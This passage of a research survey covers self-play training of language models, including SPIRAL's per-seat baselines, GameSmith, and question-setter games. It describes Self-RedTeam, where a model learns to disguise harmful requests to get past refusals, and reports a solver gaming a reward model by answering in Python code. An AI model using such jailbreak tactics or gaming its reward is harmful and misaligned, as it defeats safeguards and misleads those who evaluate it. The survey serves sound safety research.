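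Two experiments would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could train KataGo on a very wide variety of correctly evaluated circular positions, then attack it again. If new variants of the attack still worked, the network's representation would be the likely cause. Researchers could also keep the network but change how it trains against opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's method, which might discover such attacks during training. If either method removed the weakness without hand-picked positions, that would suggest self-play was the cause.

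Existing work covers only parts of this. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies regularised training to Go on a 9×9 board, but its matches against the programs GnuGo and Pachi measure ordinary strength, not resistance to an adversary. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes methods that start some self-play games from stored positions instead of the empty board. Practising the later stages of a game then takes less computation, but if the stored positions come from ordinary self-play, few of them will contain a ring.

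## Language models: one model playing both sides

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so it had no existing skills for training to damage. A language model has learned from a large amount of text before self-play begins, and careless training can make it worse at what it already does well. Researchers usually want self-play to improve the model's reasoning or its handling of harmful requests, rather than its results in a particular game. One network often plays both sides, so every update changes the learner and its opponent at the same time.

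### Long answers and noisy results

When a language model plays a game, each action is a whole response rather than a single move, and the response may contain hundreds of words of reasoning before the move itself. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the only reward is the final result, training rewards every token the model wrote in a winning game equally, including those that led to poor moves.

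A critic could reduce this noise, but for a language model it is usually a second large network. Many researchers therefore use a simpler rule called REINFORCE. If the model gave response $y$ in situation $s$ and the game ended with result $R$, the rule moves the weights along

$$(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|s),$$

where the baseline $b$ is an estimate of the usual result, so $R-b$ is the advantage.

The baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the response. Making some responses more likely must make others less likely, so $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the model's own responses. A good baseline only reduces the update's noise. In self-play, though, the usual result changes as the opponent learns, so the baseline has to change with it.

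### SPIRAL and its separate averages

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, a game in which two players trade resources they value differently. The model always plays against its current self, and the prompt states which player it is. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training lasted 400 steps, or about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs for a model with 4 billion parameters. It used PPO's clipping but no KL penalty to pull the model back towards its starting policy.

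For the baseline, SPIRAL keeps a running average of the results for each game $G$ and seat $p$. The method is called role-conditioned advantage estimation, or RAE:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

SPIRAL updates the average before subtracting it, which only multiplies the advantage by 0.95.

Suppose the first mover wins 70% of games and there are no draws. The average result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the first mover and −0.4 for the second. A single average for both seats would be zero, because every game adds a 1 and a −1. The table shows the advantages under both methods, without the factor of 0.95.

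| Seat and result | Share of games | Advantage with separate averages | Advantage with one shared average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover wins | 70% | +0.6 | +1 |
| First mover loses | 30% | −1.4 | −1 |
| Second mover wins | 30% | +1.4 | +1 |
| Second mover loses | 70% | −0.6 | −1 |

With a separate average for each seat, the advantages in each seat average to zero, and an unexpected win by the second mover counts for more than an expected win by the first. A shared average instead raises the advantages of the first mover's responses by 0.4 and lowers those of the second mover's by 0.4, regardless of quality. The effects of these shifts would cancel out over all possible responses, but a batch contains only a few of them, so the shifts add noise.

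The running average also adapts quickly. If the second mover improves until it wins half the games, the first mover's true average falls from 0.4 to 0, and the running average is expected to fall below 0.04 within 45 games. SPIRAL collects 128 samples per training step, so this takes only a few steps.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also compares each result with the average for its seat, but calculates that average from the current batch. Its training games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the two seats can have quite different typical rewards.

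A shared average can remove the learning signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a trainer that scores the same text in both seats of a zero-sum game. The text earns $r$ in one seat and $-r$ in the other, so the two updates cancel exactly. SPIRAL avoids this because the model writes a different response in each seat.

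### When the model stopped reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a model without any baseline. In a zero-sum game, this is the same as subtracting a shared average, since that average is zero. The model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per response to almost none, leaving only its moves. They call this "thinking collapse", and give figures for when it happens that vary between 100 and 200 steps in different parts of the paper. The model's score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. With RAE, responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the average score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

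The researchers attribute the collapse to noisy updates. Without RAE, the size of the updates fluctuated and then fell almost to zero, as expected if the policy had settled on one short answer. A model that always gives the same response has no alternatives to compare, so it can't easily recover.

Noise may not be the full explanation. In the example above, separate averages reduce the mean squared advantage only from 1 to 0.84. If the first mover won 95% of games, they would reduce it to 0.19. The benefit depends heavily on how unequal the seats are, and a 16% reduction seems small for such a dramatic difference in results. SPIRAL also uses each batch twice and clips the updates, so even on average the unwanted pushes may not cancel exactly. The training also had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original way of writing. A run with that penalty but no RAE would show whether the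 penalty alone could prevent the collapse.

### Fixed opponents

SPIRAL also trained models against three fixed opponents: a player that moves at random and two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player made the model collapse. Training against the two language models helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and self-play gave better results on both games and reasoning tests.

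The model trained against Gemini won none of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that it was exploiting fixed patterns in Gemini's play. At a win rate of 62.5%, the variance of the results is still 94% of what it would be in an even match, so the model had plenty left to learn from. Overfitting to one opponent is a more likely reason for the plateau than a lack of difficulty.

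At the same three steps, the self-play model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. The researchers take this as a sign of a steady challenge, but a model cycling through the same strategies could produce similar figures. In Singh's grid game, training partners scored evenly against each other despite a collapse.

Games against an outside opponent are better evidence. The 4-billion-parameter model won an average of 18.7% of games against Gemini-2.0-Flash before training and 59.5% after, across the three training games and three new ones. However, an ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% without this game training. These win rates don't measure how exploitable the models are. For Kuhn poker, researchers could calculate exploitability exactly by estimating how often the model chooses each action in each situation.

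### From games to reasoning tests

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows average scores.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
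| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, even though training included no mathematics problems. Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. The researchers suggest that the models learn general habits from the games, such as working through cases one by one. According to a GPT-4.1 classifier, late in training this habit appeared in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of game records but 28% of mathematics solutions.

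The gains were 8 to 10.5 points for the three base models, which had little or no training in following instructions, but only 1.4 and 2.0 points for the other two. This may be because self-play partly teaches a base model to reason at length and give a clear answer, which the other models had already learned.

Yuan and colleagues also found a modest gain from SPIRAL when they tested it alongside their own method, MARSHAL. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B, had already been trained to reason. It averaged 60.7 on seven tests, compared with 63.8 after SPIRAL training and 62.8 after MARSHAL training on all three games. Nearly all of SPIRAL's gain came from two tests, and it scored slightly lower than the starting model on two others.

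### GameSmith: many games, few repeats

A running average for every game works if the model plays each game often. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted far more variety. They had a language model write 26 new games by filling in parts of three templates based on SPIRAL's games. To catch mistakes, they had a different model write its own version of each game from the same rules, and they rejected any game for which the two versions gave different results. Together with the three originals, the new games made 29 families. The researchers produced 163 variants by changing rules and board sizes, and another 173 by changing only how the game appears in the text.

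SPIRAL's running averages start at zero and update slowly. If a seat's true average is 0.4, its running average is expected to be only 0.09 after five games. The model may play quite differently by the time the same variant appears again, so the old average would be out of date.

GameSmith's method, CRAB, combines two estimates instead. The model plays each chosen variant five times in a batch. For each game, CRAB takes the average result $\bar y$ of the other four from the same seat. It leaves out the game in question because a baseline must not depend on the response it is judging. CRAB also makes a prediction $m$ from the variant's rules, board size and seat, using a simple linear formula fitted to earlier batches. The baseline is

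$$b=\frac{4\bar y+\kappa m}{4+\kappa}.$$

Li and colleagues set $\kappa=4$, which gives equal weight to the mean of the other four games, $\bar y$, and the formula's prediction. If those games were three wins and a loss, $\bar y$ is 0.5. If the formula predicts 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win has an advantage of 0.7. If 4 is the correct weight, the combined estimate has half the expected squared error of either estimate alone. The prediction carries information from one variant to another, and including the current games corrects it as the model changes. CRAB also subtracts a fixed estimate of how favourable each position is, so moves within one game can have different advantages.

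Before self-play, the models learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games. The table shows average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play with RAE | After self-play with CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
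| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Li and colleagues report that RAE was unstable on this collection. Its scores peaked early, usually within 40 steps, and then fell well below their starting level for most of training. CRAB did better for every model, but it differs from RAE in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing information across variants.

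Most of the total gain came from imitation. Self-play with CRAB added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it added 2.4 points, while self-play with RAE on SPIRAL's three original games added 1.9.

The clearest evidence for variety also comes from the imitation stage. With the same number of recorded games, going from 4 to 23 game families raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 to 63.5, with the biggest improvement between 4 and 8. Adding more games from the same 29 families made little difference beyond about 1,000 records. Variety helped the model learn skills that carried over to other tasks, but this experiment had no learning opponent, so it doesn't show whether variety also makes self-play steadier.

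### Writing and refusing harmful requests

Companies often test a language model's safeguards by looking for requests that get harmful answers, then train the model to refuse them. Each round of training uses a fixed set of attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model learns to find such requests and to refuse them at the same time.

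Each game starts with a short request, which is harmful half of the time. The model first plays the attacker and rewrites the request. The rewrite should make a harmful request harder to recognise, or make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The model then plays the defender and answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

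The defender gains reward for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the reverse. If both parts are worth 1, the totals are:

| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
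| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless and helpful | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

The harmless requests are meant to stop the defender from refusing everything, which would earn an average reward of 1, compared with 2 for always responding correctly. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both players get one for using the required format. With these additions, the game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

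Liu, Jiang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simpler zero-sum game, in which refusing always scores zero. The defender can guarantee zero by refusing everything, so its expected score at equilibrium must be at least zero. This also holds for every possible request, because if the defender's expected score on one request were negative, the attacker could do better by always sending it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. The researchers interpret an expected score of at least zero as meaning that the answer is safe.

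The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy and requires an actual equilibrium, which the researchers admit is hard to reach. It also covers only the average score for each request. A defender that randomizes its answers could still sometimes answer a request harmfully, as long as the attacker never sends that request at equilibrium. With the equal weights in the table, the training rewards also give a harmful answer to a harmless request a score of zero, so a score of zero doesn't guarantee safety.

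Like SPIRAL, Self-RedTeam keeps a separate average for each role. It also divides the advantages by their standard deviation within each role, and it reports that this separate scaling was critical for learning opposite goals with one network. A KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference policy. The training data also includes 30,000 of the model's own earlier responses, to protect its conversational ability.

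They compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest measure how often disguised harmful requests succeed, XSTest measures how often the model answers harmless requests, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers its answers to GPT-4o's.

| Training | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeed, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Answers preferred, AlpacaEval |
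|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 9.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with examples | 50.5% | 12.2% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with examples | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model safer than defender-only training did, without making it refuse more harmless requests. But without the examples, both methods made the model much worse at general conversation. Adding the examples fixed this but made the model somewhat less safe. Without them, self-play took 44–48% longer than defender-only training and used 50% more training samples, which may explain part of its advantage. With them, the two methods took about the same time.

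When only the attacker was trained, against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. Once an attack works on a fixed defender, training gives the attacker little incentive to try anything else. If the defender learns to stop that attack, the attacker has to change tactics.

The trained model was still far from the theorem's ideal. X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 76% before training. Two other automated methods succeeded about 11% of the time each, down from 22% and 17%. These rates are only a lower limit on how exploitable the model is.

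*MAGIC* (2026) and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) instead use separate attacker and defender networks and freeze one while the other learns, so that neither trains against a changing opponent. Both also include harmless requests in the defender's training.

### Setting questions and answering them

A language model can also write its own training questions. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Language Self-Play, in which one model alternates between setting questions and answering them. It writes several answers to each question, and a reward model scores them. As the solver, the language model learns to prefer answers that score above the average for that question. Its reward for setting the question is the negative of that average, so harder questions earn more.

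This game is flawed because a meaningless question can be even harder to answer well than a difficult one. A KL penalty towards the original model discourages meaningless questions, but in some experiments the game still degenerated into nonsense. The solver also learned to exploit one reward model by answering most questions in Python code, which scored well whether or not the code helped.

Kuba and colleagues therefore asked the original model to rate each question and answer on seven criteria, such as clarity and usefulness, and added the rating to both players' rewards. Both players now benefited from sensible exchanges, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The researchers report that training could continue almost indefinitely.

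Kuba and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. Ties are common, so the original would win about a third of the time against itself. Models trained by self-play won 40.1% of comparisons without the quality rating and 40.6% with it, while a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9%. When training continued from the Alpaca model, self-play raised the win rate to 43.1% with the rating but lowered it to 40.0% without it.

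*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead checks that every question has an answer. The question-setter receives a known answer, searches a collection of documents and writes a question that leads to that answer. Before the real attempt, the solver must answer the question using the documents the question-setter found. If it fails, the trainer discards the question.

The question-setter could still write questions that passed the check but couldn't be answered by searching. If it had found five biographies, for example, it could ask who was born first, which is easy to answer from those five alone but impossible from an open search. Mixing four unrelated documents into the check made this harder. On questions that require combining several facts, average accuracy was 36.7% without a check, 38.2% with a basic check and 41.6% with the extra documents.

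They also trained each role against a fixed copy of the other. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering tests, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| What learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 41.5% |
| Solver only | 44.2% |
| Question-setter only | 41.7% |
| Both | 49.5% |

When only the solver learned, it soon got about 90% of the training questions right, and its accuracy on two separate tests rose and then fell. When both learned, the solver's training accuracy eventually dipped slightly because the questions became harder, but its test results continued to improve. The changing opponent helped here, provided the trainer filtered out impossible questions.

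Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, change the question-setter's goal. If the solver gets a share $r$ of its answers right, the question-setter earns

$$e^{-18(r-0.5)^2},$$

or nothing if the solver gets all or none of them right. With eight answers, four correct ones earn a reward of 1, two earn 0.32 and one earns 0.08. The most rewarding questions are those the solver gets right half of the time, which also give it the most information. AlphaStar's rule for choosing evenly matched opponents follows the same principle, but in SPELL the question-setter no longer benefits from making the solver fail.

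In SPELL, one model writes the questions, answers them and judges the answers. Each question produces 8 answers and 64 judgments, so judging could dominate the updates to the shared network. Yang and colleagues keep only about an eighth of all samples, chosen to balance the three roles.

### Few tests of opponent pools

Most of these methods use only the current model or one frozen partner. As of 2026, researchers have published few tests of opponent pools or moving reference policies in language-model self-play. Savcı tested moving references in small games, not language models.

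Storage and memory requirements may be one reason. At two bytes per parameter, every checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter model takes up 8 GB, and playing against one requires a second model in memory. A pool of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared model, would need much less of both. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses adapters to train against a frozen copy from the previous round of training, in a repeated game between a hider and a seeker. At the start of training, self-play ended with average scores of +6.8 for the seeker and −6.8 for the hider. After training, the averages were +17 and −17. The rules may favour the seeker, but training widened the gap even with a frozen opponent.

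Two methods from January 2026 reuse earlier interactions or models in other ways. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) stores interactions in which the model did badly and trains on them again, so that it doesn't forget how to handle old attacks. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) improves a method in which a model learns to prefer human-written answers to those of its previous version. As the model improves, its answers become so similar to the human ones that it learns very little from this comparison. The new method also compares the model's latest answers with those of the original model, which never change, so there is still a difference to learn from.

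Singh's remedy for the collapse in the grid game would not require storing old policies. One agent's opponent made random moves in 20% of games, which was enough to prevent the collapse. A random opponent may be too weak for language models, given what happened when SPIRAL used it as the only opponent. A direct test would train three copies of the same model, one against its current self, one against a pool of old adapters and one against a mixture of the two, then train a new opponent against each copy.
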